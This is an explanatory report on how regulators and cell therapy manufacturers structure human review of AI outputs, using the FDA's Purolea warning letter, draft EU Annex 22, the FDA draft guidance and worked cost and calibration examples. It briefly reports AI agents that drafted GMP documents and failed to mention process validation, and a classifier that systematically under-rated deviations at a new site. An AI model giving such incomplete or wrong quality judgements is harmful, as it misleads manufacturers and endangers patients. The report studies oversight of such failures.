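In an April 2026 warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small Michigan manufacturer of homeopathic products, the FDA applied the quality unit's duties to the use of AI. The letter shows how the agency reads the general rules, but it is not evidence of how cell therapy plants use AI or how inspectors would treat those plants.

According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), Purolea told inspectors that it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make every batch. Purolea had not adequately reviewed these documents for accuracy or GMP compliance. The FDA treated this as a violation of § 211.22(c), which makes the quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications.

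The agency also cited Purolea under § 211.100, the rule on production and process controls, for distributing products without process validation. The company replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. The agent had made no recommendation about validation for anyone to reject, so a review gate by itself would not have caught the omission; that required a person who already knew the rules.

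Purolea's problems went beyond its use of AI. Inspectors found insects and filth in the facility, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit had not ensured that staff reviewed batch records before release or followed established procedures. Because Purolea had so many basic failures, the letter cannot show how the FDA would judge a competent company whose reviewers had missed a subtle AI error.

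Purolea had already stopped production. If it resumes and uses AI for GMP activities, the FDA requires in its letter that any output or recommendation from an AI agent be "reviewed and cleared by an authorized human representative" of the quality unit. The quality unit regulations do not contain the word "human", so the letter makes explicit a requirement that they only imply.

*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, an attorney who thought the problem was that nobody had reviewed the AI-drafted documents and nobody at the company knew enough to recognise that they were wrong. Richardson did not think the FDA objected to drafting documents with AI. A signature from someone without that knowledge would have met the formal requirements for approval without improving the documents.

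The scope of the clearance requirement is less clear. Read literally, "any output" would include a proposed harvest time, and the quality unit would have to clear every such proposal. The letter's examples are procedures and specifications, which the unit must approve anyway, so a narrower reading seems more likely. A warning letter also addresses one company's violations and does not create a rule for the industry. A cell therapy manufacturer that lets production staff approve harvest recommendations would still be wise to have the quality unit approve the procedure that gives them that authority.

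## What draft rules on AI ask of the reviewer

The FDA's letter to Purolea requires a person to clear an AI agent's output, but it sets no standard for how well that person must check it. Two regulatory drafts from 2025 go further. A draft EU annex on AI would let manufacturers test a model less if they monitor the people who use its output. An FDA draft links the amount of testing to how much other evidence supports the decision. Neither draft is binding, and the EU annex may never apply to cell therapies, but both show what regulators think a reviewer can contribute.

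### The jobs that draft Annex 22 gives to people

In 2025, while revising Annex 11 on computerised systems, EU inspectors decided to write a separate annex on AI, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). They worked on it with PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, and the draft was open for public comment from July to October 2025. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, as the draft is titled, covers models that have learned from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would probably cover software that recommends a harvest time and tools that classify deviations.

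Under clause 3.1, an expert in the manufacturing process is responsible for describing what the model is for. The description must cover the inputs the model will receive, including rare variations, and any limitations or misleading inputs. The company must approve it before acceptance testing starts. For the FACER harvest forecast, the expert would have to describe slow-growing cells, bubbles on the glucose sensor and a half-day loss of readings. The developers came across all of these, but with six runs they are unlikely to have seen everything that can go wrong.

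A process expert also defines the acceptance criteria, the results a model must achieve before the company can use it. Clause 4.3 says the criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the company has to know how well its staff do the job now. Brian Drapeau, who has run sterile-manufacturing tests for much of his career, writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that most companies have never measured the error rate of the human process they want to automate.

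For deviations, a plant could get a baseline by asking several experts to reclassify old cases without seeing the original answers. A baseline for harvest timing is harder to get, because staff can harvest each culture only once and never find out how it would have turned out a day later. The plant can still measure forecasting, by asking operators to write down the cell count they expect in two days and comparing their errors with the model's.

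Under clause 8.2, the system should record during testing which features of the data led to each classification or decision, for example with a heat map over an image. Whoever approves the test results should also review those features. A model that sorts cell images by background brightness might score well in one laboratory, and this review is a chance to notice the problem before the model is used in another. The clause applies only to testing, so a reviewer at a gate might never see what led to a particular recommendation.

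Under clause 9.2 of the draft, the company should consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence in an answer is very low. The draft does not specify what happens next, but presumably a person decides. Returning "undecided" only helps if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The FACER forecast would do poorly here, because the true cell count often fell outside its predicted range.

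### Less testing in exchange for a monitored reviewer

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 matter most for review gates. They apply when a model provides input to a person's decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model. Under clause 3.3, the description of intended use should include the operator's responsibility, and the company should train its operators and check that they perform consistently, as it would for any other manual process. Clause 10.5 adds that the company should keep records and, depending on how critical the process is and how much testing the model has had, may also need "a consistent review and/or test of every output".

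In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a trade in which the company tests the model less and the reviewer becomes a documented and monitored part of the process. Bhandari considers the reviewer's part harder, because most teams have far more practice testing software than showing that people review consistently.

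The draft requires enough test data to measure performance with adequate statistical confidence, both overall and in each relevant subgroup. As an illustration, a company would need about 300 test cases without a single error to show with 95% confidence that a model is wrong less than 1% of the time. The FACER forecast was tested on one run that was new to the model. Makers of autologous therapies have an obvious reason to want a reviewer to make up for some of the missing tests, because a small company could then start using such a model years earlier.

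Whether a reviewer makes up for reduced testing depends partly on how often the model is wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that full testing would limit a company to models that are wrong 2% of the time. If a less-tested model is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, 2% of decisions are still wrong after review. If the model is wrong 20% of the time, the same reviewer lets through 4%. A company that has cut back on testing does not know which of these rates applies, so however carefully it measures its reviewers, it still needs to know roughly how often the model is wrong.

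The wording of clause 3.3 is also weak because it refers to consistent performance, and a reviewer who approves every recommendation is consistent. To find out whether reviewers catch errors, the company has to give them some recommendations it already knows are wrong, which the draft does not require.

Bhandari describes a European client whose tool read descriptions of deviations and proposed a risk class for each, which the quality team approved. A periodic review later compared the results by site and found that every deviation from one site was rated low or medium. Some should have been high. The developers had trained the model on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. When a description lacked terms the model recognized, such as "sterile", the model rated the deviation low, or medium at best.

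This anecdote comes from one consultant and includes no counts, but the mechanism is believable. Each classification looked plausible on its own, so a more careful reviewer might well have approved it too. Testing the model on the packaging site's deviations would probably have exposed the problem, and Clause 3.2 lists geographical site among the characteristics companies can use to divide their test data. A company that relied on reviewers instead of that test would have given up the check most likely to find the error.

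The draft keeps some protection against this. Under the draft, companies should regularly monitor the model's performance and whether its inputs still match the intended use, even if they have reduced the initial testing. They should also assess any change in how they use the model. Bhandari's client found its error through a review of this kind, but only after the quality team had been approving wrong classifications for months. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

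The trade seems sound when the reviewer has an independent way to check each recommendation. An operator who sees only a harvest forecast has little to check it against, but counting the cells before approving the harvest can reveal a bad forecast even when it looks plausible. Clause 10.5 allows "review and/or test" of every output, and here the test is far more useful than the review.

If a company tests its model fully, clauses 3.3 and 10.5 no longer require the company to monitor the operator. This leaves another gap, because people may check a model less carefully once they know it has passed its tests, and its remaining errors will be rarer and easier to miss.

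### Why the draft excludes language models

The draft limits critical uses to models that are static, meaning they do not change during use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI, including language models, from these uses. For non-critical work, companies may use generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that its output is suitable.

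Under the draft, a company could not use a language model for a critical task even if a person checked every output. Drapeau argues that clauses 3.3 and 10.5 already show how to control generative AI, by placing a qualified person at the decision point. That may be a sensible policy, but the clauses apply only to models that the draft allows.

The draft does not explain the exclusion, but its other requirements suggest reasons. Drapeau identifies four that are hard to apply to a language model:

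- Companies must show that nobody used the test data in training. A company that buys a language model usually cannot inspect the training data, so it cannot show this.
- Companies must record which features led to a result. A language model can write a plausible explanation of its answer, but the explanation may not match how it reached that answer.
- A confidence threshold needs a meaningful confidence score. A language model can assign a high probability to a sentence that is false.
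- Companies must control changes to the model. If the supplier hosts it, the supplier can change it without the manufacturer noticing.

These are good reasons for caution, but variable output is not one. A deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time, and always choosing the most likely next word can make a language model much more repeatable without making it more accurate. Drapeau also points out that drug makers already rely on things that vary, such as cell-based potency tests and people. Manufacturers control that variation by measuring it and setting limits. This is much harder to do for a language model that can fail in ways nobody has listed.

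The requirement for a static model could also exclude simpler software. The draft's glossary defines a static model as one whose parameters have all been "finally set". The FACER forecast estimates some of its values afresh from each batch's readings, so it might not meet a literal reading of that definition. That would be odd, because no estimates carry over from one patient's batch to the next, and the same readings should always give the same forecast.

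The exclusion also depends on what counts as critical, meaning a "direct impact" on safety, quality or data integrity, but the draft does not define "direct impact". A company could argue that its language model affects a batch only indirectly, because a person approves everything it writes. If inspectors accepted that argument, the exclusion would cover very little, but rejecting it could prohibit even a model that only drafts deviation summaries.

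The annex received about 1,300 public comments, according to notes from a February 2026 meeting (EMA, 2026). At the meeting, trade associations objected to the exclusion and asked for a more flexible approach that could allow generative AI in critical uses if there were a robust way to manage the risks. The regulators replied that they had no position yet.

By May the drafting team was openly considering a change. In an interview about the comments, *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (Cuddy and O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the EU inspectors' group, said the team had to decide whether to stop sorting models by type and instead look at a model's impact on product quality and patient safety, and at how the company could reduce the risks. Many commenters had also asked for a section on training data and bias, which would be relevant to a case like the packaging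 site.

### What EMA asked the experts

EMA held a workshop on these issues on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with the second day open only to the drafting group. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions, most of which were about guardrails, controls placed around a model to prevent, detect or contain bad output. A simple guardrail might block a deviation summary that cites a batch number missing from the plant's records.

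EMA asked how reliably guardrails can stop made-up data and incorrect recommendations, and what should happen when they fail. It asked what level and form of human oversight are still needed once guardrails are in place, and whether this is enough to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of the two would be enough.

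That last question is especially relevant to harvest and release. Guardrails are good at catching output that breaks a known rule, such as a harvest time outside the approved window. A forecast that is wrong by a day but still within the window would pass, and the reviewer would have to catch the error alone. Guardrails may also weaken review, because a reviewer who knows that software has already screened a recommendation has less reason to look closely. EMA would therefore need evidence on how guardrails and reviewers perform together, as well as separately.

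EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists a 35-minute talk on human oversight, followed by 20 minutes of questions. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, but the scheduled speakers on all six topics were from industry or professional associations. They know how plants work, but may not be the most likely to argue that some decisions should stay off limits to AI.

EMA expected the workshop to produce a report, but it does not appear to have published either that report or a final annex by early December 2026. In February, EMA expected to publish the annex by the end of the year. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) schedules the final text to go from the inspectors to the European Commission in the last quarter of 2026, while EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 for publication. Pharmaceutical Online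 still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November. The inspectors planned to meet again on 25 and 26 November, so the text may be close to final, but the published exclusion of generative AI has not changed.

### Whether the EU rules would cover a cell therapy plant

Even a final Annex 22 would probably not directly bind cell and gene therapy makers in the EU. These makers must follow other parts of the GMP guide only where Part IV refers to them, and Part IV dates from 2017, long before inspectors began drafting the annex.

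A revision of Part IV is under way, but its planned scope makes it unlikely to add a reference. EMA's *Concept paper on the revision of Part IV Guidelines* (2025) mentions automated technology among the developments that the new version should embrace, but limits the revision to the sections on sterile manufacture. The timetable called for a draft in September 2026 and adoption by the inspectors in March 2027.

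NSF (2025), a testing and certification organisation, notes that the PIC/S guide covers advanced therapies in Annex 2A, which states that the rest of the guide also applies. If PIC/S adopts Annex 22, a cell therapy plant in a country that follows the guide would therefore have to comply with Annex 22, while a similar plant in the EU would not. It is hard to see a safety reason for that difference.

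An EU plant would still have duties under Part IV. The European Commission expects the manufacturer to fully validate any use of automated equipment outside the supplier's recommendations. If a closed machine leaves few chances to test the cells during production, the manufacturer should monitor the critical process parameters continuously, if technically possible, and keep the data in the batch record. These requirements do not cover how to test a model or monitor a reviewer. EU inspectors might well consult Annex 22 when they find an AI model in a cell therapy plant, and a company that has followed it will be better prepared to answer their questions.

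The EU AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but this requirement probably does not apply to most review gates in a cell therapy plant. As adopted in 2024, the Act's list of high-risk uses includes areas such as hiring, education and policing, but not the manufacture of medicines. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, including many medical devices, so the requirement could apply to production equipment certified under device law.

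Egan and colleagues argue that their harvest forecast is low risk under the Act because it performs a narrow task. That exemption is for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Harvest forecasting does not appear to be on the list, so the forecast probably does not need the exemption. This could change, because the EU has been amending the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to EMA, Commission staff agreed in June 2026 to set out what the final text would mean for medicines regulation.

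### How the FDA draft weighs a model against other evidence

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) covers any type of AI model that produces information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, including information that manufacturers use to comply with GMP. It leaves out uses such as planning internal work or drafting regulatory submissions, if they do not affect patients, drug quality or study results. Like other FDA guidance, it would recommend an approach, not require it. It was still a draft in August 2026, according to Drapeau.

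A company first states the question the model will help answer. It then defines the model's role and what other information will go into the answer, and assesses the risk. Next, it plans and runs the tests, documents the results, and decides whether the model is good enough for that role. The riskier the model, the stricter its acceptance criteria should be.

The FDA bases this risk on two factors, which the company rates separately. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking its likelihood into account. More evidence from other sources lowers the influence but does not change the consequence.

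In the draft's manufacturing example, the maker of an injectable drug sold in multidose vials wants an AI system to check how full every vial is from images. Fill volume is a critical quality attribute, and a wrong volume could lead to dosing errors, so the consequence of an error is high. But the manufacturer also independently measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

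Another example, from a clinical trial, has no such check. The model alone determines which patients can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because the model's influence and the consequence of the decision are both high.

The vial example slightly overstates what the sample test can catch. Even a small sample will reveal that a filling machine underfills every vial, but it can easily miss occasional errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 vials in a batch of 10,000 are underfilled and the manufacturer measures 20. The chance that the sample includes any of the 50 is about 10%. In the other 90% of such batches, only the AI system could find the underfilled vials, so its influence is high for this kind of error. A company should therefore determine which of the model's errors its independent evidence would reveal.

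The same reasoning applies to the harvest forecast. The model's influence is high if an operator approves a harvest after seeing only the forecast, because the model then supplies nearly all the evidence. Its influence is low if the forecast only sets the time for a confirmatory count, as Egan and colleagues suggested. Even then, the risk would presumably be medium, as with the vials, because losing a patient's only batch is a serious consequence.

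The two drafts differ most on this point. Annex 22 lets a company reduce its testing because a trained and monitored person makes the decision. In the FDA draft, the model's influence depends on evidence, and a reviewer who looks only at the model's output adds none. Under that draft, oversight should increase with the model's risk, but it isn't a reason to rate the risk lower. The FDA's approach seems better here. It would have called into question the review process at Bhandari's client, where the quality team approved every classification but apparently had no separate assessment to compare it with.

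A weakness of the FDA's approach is that its ratings depend on judgement. A company that wants to do less testing can describe its model as one input among many, even if staff follow the model's advice every time. Records of how often reviewers disagree with the model would help show whether its influence is really low, although reviewers would also rarely disagree with a very good model.

### Official statements since the drafts

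FDA officials have stressed human responsibility without requiring a person to approve every output. *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports a talk by Tina Kiang, who directs the agency's division for drug quality regulations and guidance. Kiang said that an AI model "does not make decisions for anybody" and that people ultimately make them. She added that the quality unit controls how a manufacturer uses AI and its output.

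That fits the narrower reading of the Purolea letter. Kiang said that companies should validate models for their particular use and keep the records available for inspectors, so the FDA still expects validation, even though its draft uses the term "credibility".

In January 2026, EMA and the FDA jointly published guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development. The principles do not bind manufacturers. At the February meeting reported by EMA, trade associations asked for templates, checklists and worked examples of the evidence that regulators expect. The regulators warned them not to hope for too much detail, because many of the answers depend on context. The two agencies are also preparing a shared glossary of about 50 AI terms, which could help if it settles what "human-in-the-loop" means.

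More specific US guidance may be coming. Eglovitch (2026), in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, reports that in July the FDA's main drug centre added a document on AI in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations to its plans. The document will deal with computer software assurance, an approach that focuses testing on the software functions whose failure would do the most harm. In a review gate, an obvious candidate for such testing would be the function that keeps the pump locked until someone approves the harvest. However, the centre is not obliged to follow its plans, and a different FDA centre regulates cell and gene therapies. That centre helped prepare the 2025 draft, but it is unclear whether the new guidance will cover its products.

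## Choosing where a gate goes and which cases reach it

The law reserves batch release and a few other decisions for people, but manufacturers largely choose which other automated outputs need approval. They cannot require approval for every output, because a bioreactor's controller may act thousands of times in one run. They therefore have to list the outputs, judge the risk of each and decide where approval is worth the delay. When a decision comes up hundreds of times a year, they may also choose which cases a person reviews.

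### Listing the outputs

There appears to be no published list of this kind for a cell therapy plant, but engineers use something similar to qualify equipment. *Embracing the Unknown* (Vidiere, White and Haycocks, 2024) describes a risk assessment for cell and gene therapy facilities that has one row for each step in a machine's operating sequence. In its example, an equipment washer, the row for the detergent wash gives the step's purpose, the important parameters (detergent concentration, temperature and flow), what could go wrong, the alarms and controls, and the remaining risk. A small group drafts the table, and operations and maintenance staff then review it.

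The same table works for software if the team adds a column for the software's output at each step and what happens next. An output belongs in the table if changing it could affect the cells or the batch's status. This includes outputs that aren't recommendations, such as a glucose reading that controls a pump. The team can check the table by identifying which software can change each pump, valve and status field.

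Tools that only sort information are easy to overlook when choosing where gates go, but a tool that moves 40 of a batch record's 600 entries to the top of the screen largely determines which ones will get a careful look. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*, Arif Azad, a validation director at Pfizer, says that controls may be lighter for an AI tool that only organizes information. That is reasonable for a search function, but less so for a tool that prioritizes entries for review.

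Some automated outputs come from outside the manufacturing plant. In France, a hospital cell therapy unit checks the collected cells, handles them if necessary and ships them for manufacturing, according to *Quality risk management of the chimeric antigen receptor T cell pharmaceutical circuit* (2020). Software that helps the hospital time a collection could therefore affect a batch before the manufacturer receives any cells.

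### Judging the risk

The standard framework is *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (European Medicines Agency, 2023), from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and industry agree common rules for medicines. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Some methods add detectability, the ability to discover a hazard. The assessment should be more formal when a decision is more uncertain, important or complex, so a new harvest model needs a more formal assessment than a familiar pH controller.

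Harm under Q9 includes damage to health from a loss of product quality or availability. A needless rejection or a long delay can therefore count as harm, just as releasing a bad product does.

Many companies score these factors. *Compliance with Good Manufacturing Practice in the Assessment of Immunomodulation Potential*, a study of stromal cells from umbilical cords, multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection to get a "risk priority number". Severity and occurrence are scored from 1 to 5, and a high detection score conventionally means a failure is hard to detect.

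Multiplying severity, occurrence and detection scores can give a serious failure the same total as a minor one. Suppose a premature harvest scores 5 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection, while a misfiled document scores 2, 5 and 2. Both come to 20, but only the harvest can deprive a patient of the treatment. Bioprocess Online (2026) calls such rating tables "highly subjective" and recommends fixing the severity of an outcome first, then estimating how likely it is. That seems better for gates, because a low probability can't then obscure a disastrous outcome.

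Detectability can also mislead, because an error may be found too late to correct. A cell count taken just after harvest will reliably show that the forecast was wrong, but by then the harvest is over. A register for gates should therefore have a separate column for reversibility.

The register also needs to state how long each decision can wait before the delay harms the cells. Q9 does not list this as a separate factor, but one of its questions is whether controlling one risk introduces another, and a gate always introduces delay. *A-CELL*, a hypothetical CAR-T case study from the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group, describes formulation as time-sensitive because the harvested cells sit in poor conditions without nutrients. The cells may burst if operators add the freezing protectant too quickly, and the protectant becomes toxic if they add it too slowly or too warm.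 Approval should therefore come before formulation starts.

A time limit is useful only if the company compares it with how long approval takes. Suppose a feed can wait two hours, and supervisors usually answer within 20 minutes but take four hours on one night in ten. The average wait is within the limit, but a culture will sometimes starve before anyone approves the feed. To prevent this, the company could have the software make its recommendation earlier, put an approver on the night shift, or let the software feed the cells within approved limits.

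Q9 supports that last option. It accepts rule-based decisions, in which limits based on an earlier understanding of the risks trigger predetermined actions without a new assessment each time. But companies cannot use risk management to justify what the regulations forbid, so a QP must still certify a batch even if its risk score is low.

### A register for one CAR-T run

The register below covers a hypothetical autologous run of about 12 days, the average length given in *CAR T Cell Nanosymbionts*. All entries, including the time limits, are illustrative. A real plant would have to measure how long its own cells tolerate each delay.

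| Decision | Consequence of an error | Time limit | Approver | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the collected cells | Wasted run, or a needless second collection | 12 hours | Quality unit, after consulting the physician | Approval each time |
| Adjust gas and pH | Slow growth or dead cells; reversible if brief | Minutes | Quality unit approves the limits | Automatic within limits |
| Add medium | Underfed or diluted cells; usually reversible | 2 hours | Quality unit approves the limits; production supervisor approves anything beyond them | Automatic within limits |
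| Schedule an extra cell count | Some cells lost, small contamination risk, or a count taken too late | 8 hours | Quality unit approves the limits | Automatic within limits |
| Harvest | Too few cells, or cells that persist less well; irreversible | 6 hours | Production supervisor | Approval each time |
| Set the formulation volume | Wrong cell concentration or dose; hard to reverse | 1 hour, before formulation starts | Production supervisor | Approval each time |
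| Classify a deviation | Serious problem gets too little investigation; reversible until the product is used | 1 day | Quality unit | Approval each time |
| Release, reject or discard the batch | Unsafe treatment, or loss of the patient's only batch | Several days if frozen | QP in the EU and UK; quality unit in the US | No automation |

The limits for adding medium have to cover repeated additions as well as single ones. The quality unit might allow up to 50 mL at a time and 200 mL a day. Without the daily limit, a faulty glucose sensor could trigger a long series of permitted 50 mL additions. If an addition would exceed either limit, the software can only recommend it and wait for the supervisor to decide.

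A manufacturer could avoid the harvest gate by fixing the harvest day. *A-CELL* describes a choice between accepting a variable yield on a set day and varying the day to suit each patient's cells. A fixed day makes scheduling easier and leaves no recommendation to approve, but the FACER cultures grew at such different rates that a variable day with a gate looks better.

"No automation" in the last row means that software does not propose the outcome. This is stricter than the law, which requires a person to decide but does not forbid a recommendation. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes AI recommending and people deciding as common in batch release. The register is stricter because the QP or quality unit has to consider the whole record anyway, so a proposed verdict would save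 little time and might influence how they read the record. Software could still flag a missing entry, which is one of the uses Azad suggests.

The time limit for release is based only on harm to the cells, not on harm to the patient from waiting. *Safety, efficacy and total cost of point-of-care manufactured anti-CD19 CAR-T cell therapy* reports a trial in India in which the time from collection to infusion was nine days. One extra day for a signature would have lengthened that time by 11%.

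Under Q9, companies should revisit their risk decisions after planned changes as well as failures. The deviation tool that Bhandari described in Pharmaceutical Online was moved to a packaging site, which should have prompted a review of its entry in any such register.

### When a case is worth reviewing

Within a single type of decision, some cases need human review more than others. *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control* (Ballerini, 2026), which is about clinical research, suggests weighing the impact of an error, the model's uncertainty and how easily a reviewer can understand the output. Romero-Obon and colleagues likewise link the form of human involvement to the decision's criticality and the model's confidence. Neither source gives a formula, but comparing the expected cost with and without review produces one.

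Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, and L the loss if the error takes effect. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer with a catch rate of c stops that share of the wrong recommendations, so the expected loss falls to p × (1 − c) × L. The review itself costs r, which includes staff time and any harm from delay. Review is worthwhile when:

p × (1 − c) × L + r < p × L

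Rearranging gives:

p × c × L > r

The left side is the loss the reviewer can expect to prevent. Dividing both sides by c × L gives r / (c × L) as the threshold that p must exceed for a case to go to a person.

*The potential of microfluidic cell analysis in CAR T cell therapy manufacturing* puts the manufacturing cost at $170,000 to $220,000 per batch, which is a starting point for L at harvest. If L is $200,000 and, for illustration, a review costs $500 and catches half the errors, the threshold is 500 / (0.5 × 200,000), or 0.5%. No published harvest forecast has a demonstrated error rate close to that low, so a person should review every harvest. Including the patient's loss in L would lower the threshold further.

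Some decisions can be made without putting a value on the patient's loss. If the main harm from review is a chance d that waiting will ruin the batch, then r is roughly d × L. L cancels out, and the rule becomes p × c > d. Suppose that 1% of automatic feeds would ruin a batch and a supervisor would catch half of them, saving 0.5% of batches. If waiting for the supervisor ruins 2% of batches, the gate ruins four times as many batches as it saves.

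People can easily overlook the catch rate, c, when the stakes are high. If c is close to zero, as it may be for a reviewer who sees only the forecast, review prevents almost nothing, however large L is.

Extra information helps a reviewer only if it distinguishes good cases from bad ones. In *Clonal Hematopoiesis does not influence manufacturing of Chimeric Antigen Receptor (CAR) T-Cells*, 7 of 49 collections ended in termination, so software that recommended starting every run would have been wrong about 14% of the time by that measure. The researchers found certain mutations in patients' blood cells in 4 of the 7 terminated cases, but also in half of the 34 successful ones. A reviewer who relied on that test would reject nearly the same share of good collections as bad ones.

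Wrong rejections also have a cost, which the simple rule leaves out. If a reviewer rejects a share f of correct recommendations, and each such rejection costs M, the rule becomes:

p × c × L > r + (1 − p) × f × M

Suppose a harvest recommendation has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an unnecessary day's wait costs $20,000 in lost quality. With the earlier figures, review prevents an expected loss of $5,000. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good recommendations, the right side comes to $2,400, so the gate is still worthwhile. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 30%, it comes to $6,200, and the plant would do better without that reviewer.

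Research on collected cells usually sets its cut-offs differently. Both *Impact of cellular composition and T‐cell senescence of mononuclear cell concentrates* and *Peripheral Blood CD4/CD8 Ratio Predicts Out‐of‐Specification Products in Lisocabtagene Maraleucel Manufacturing* used Youden's index, which selects the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of failures flagged) and specificity (the share of successes not flagged).

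Youden's index minimizes the total loss only if the cost of a missed failure, divided by the cost of a false alarm, equals the ratio of successes to failures in the sample. The first study had 34 successes and 22 failures, a ratio of about 1.5. In the second, five of the 21 patients analysed had out-of-specification products, a ratio of 3.2. These ratios depend on the mix of patients, not on what an error costs. With a $500 review that catches half the errors in a $200,000 decision, a missed failure costs as much as about 200 false alarms, so a plant should flag far more cases than Youden's index suggests. The first study also calculated a cut-off with sensitivity above 90%, which is better suited to a gate.

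### Confidence scores and calibration

To apply the rule case by case, the software needs an estimate of p for each recommendation. Many models produce a confidence score, but 99% confidence corresponds to a 1% chance of error only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 99 of every 100 recommendations with that score are right.

Suppose a company with several plants uses a model that proposes to classify 1,000 deviations a year as minor. Wrongly classifying a deviation as minor costs $5,000 on average. A review costs $60 and catches 60% of errors. Review therefore saves money on average when the probability of error is above 60 / (0.6 × 5,000), or 2%, so a person should review every case with a confidence score below 98%.

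The model gives 800 cases a score of 99% and the other 200 a score of 90%. The company therefore sends the 200 to a reviewer, a review rate of 20%. If the scores are accurate, 8 of the 800 unreviewed cases are wrong, along with 20 of the 200 reviewed ones. The reviewer catches 12 of those 20, so 16 errors take effect in total.

If the model is overconfident and is right in only 95% of the cases it scores at 99%, the routing stays the same, but 40 errors go through without review instead of 8. The table compares this policy with reviewing all 1,000 cases.

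| Policy | Confidence scores | Errors that take effect | Cost of review | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review cases below 98% | Accurate | 16 | $12,000 | $92,000 |
| Review every case | Accurate | About 11 | $60,000 | $116,000 |
| Review cases below 98% | Overconfident | 48 | $12,000 | $252,000 |
| Review every case | Overconfident | 24 | $60,000 | $180,000 |

An error of four percentage points in the scores is enough to reverse the choice. The company might not notice, because the extra errors are all in cases that nobody reviews.

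A model can also be calibrated overall but badly miscalibrated for one group. Suppose 700 of the 800 high-confidence cases come from a sterile manufacturing site and include 2 errors, while the other 100 come from a packaging site and include 6. The overall error rate is 1%, as the score implies, but the packaging site's rate is 6%, three times the threshold, so a person should review every case from that site.

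Forecasts of a quantity have the same problem when their stated range is too narrow, as it often was in the FACER study. A model might forecast 2.4 billion cells for a patient who needs at least 2 billion. If it gives a standard deviation of 0.1 billion and its errors follow a bell curve, the chance of falling short appears to be about 1 in 30,000. With the harvest figures used earlier, review would then prevent an expected loss of about $3 but cost $500. If the standard deviation is really 13%, similar to the average error in that study, the chance of falling short is about 10% and review would prevent an expected loss of about $10,000.

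Calibration can also deteriorate after a model goes into use. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that a model's performance may decline when its input data change, even while measures such as processor and memory use look normal. In a cell therapy plant, a new growth medium or a sicker group of patients could cause this. The company would need to recheck its scores after such a change and send more cases to a person in the meantime.

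The threshold should depend on the model's recommendation as well as its confidence. Wrongly classifying a deviation as major might cost only $600 for an unnecessary investigation. With the same reviewer, the threshold for a "major" classification is 60 / (0.6 × 600), or about 17%. At a 5% chance of error, a person would therefore review a "minor" classification but not a "major" one.

### Reviewing everything or only the exceptions

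Under review by exception, a person reviews only the decisions that meet a trigger, and the rest take effect automatically. Ballerini lists low confidence, anomalies and input data outside the expected range as possible triggers. The "undecided" results in draft Annex 22 could serve as another. The quality unit would have to approve the triggers in advance, as it does the limits for adding medium.

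The main argument for reviewing every case is that reviewers then see the errors a model makes with high confidence, which a confidence trigger would let through. An input check may catch some of these errors, but only if someone anticipated the kind of input that causes them. Full review also suits decisions that are rare and expensive. A plant making 500 autologous batches a year has fewer than two harvests a day to approve, so even careful review takes little staff time.

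The case for review by exception rests on the reviewer's limited attention. Ballerini argues that people's ability to evaluate AI outputs declines rapidly when they have to review large volumes. If that is right, the catch rate in the table should be lower for 1,000 cases than for 200. Suppose it falls from 60% to 30% when the reviewer has to look at everything. With accurate scores, about 20 errors would then take effect under full review, compared with 16 under review by exception, and full review would cost the company five times as much. The evidence on human reviewers addresses how much catch rates actually fall.

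Legal duties limit what a company can save by routing cases. In the US, the quality unit must review all production records before release, so routing could only spare it a separate review of each initial classification.

For the run in the register, full review seems right for starting, harvest and formulation, where errors are serious and cases are few. Review by exception makes more sense for routine feeding, where delay does more harm than most errors. Either approach could suit deviation classification. A new tool should start with full review, because the company does not yet know how far to trust its scores.

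To review only exceptions later, the company would need evidence that the cases it plans to stop reviewing are misclassified less often than the threshold. With a threshold of 2%, about 150 randomly chosen cases would show this with 95% confidence if experts reclassified them blind and found no errors. Ordinary approval records are not enough, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors has recorded the other 40% as correct.

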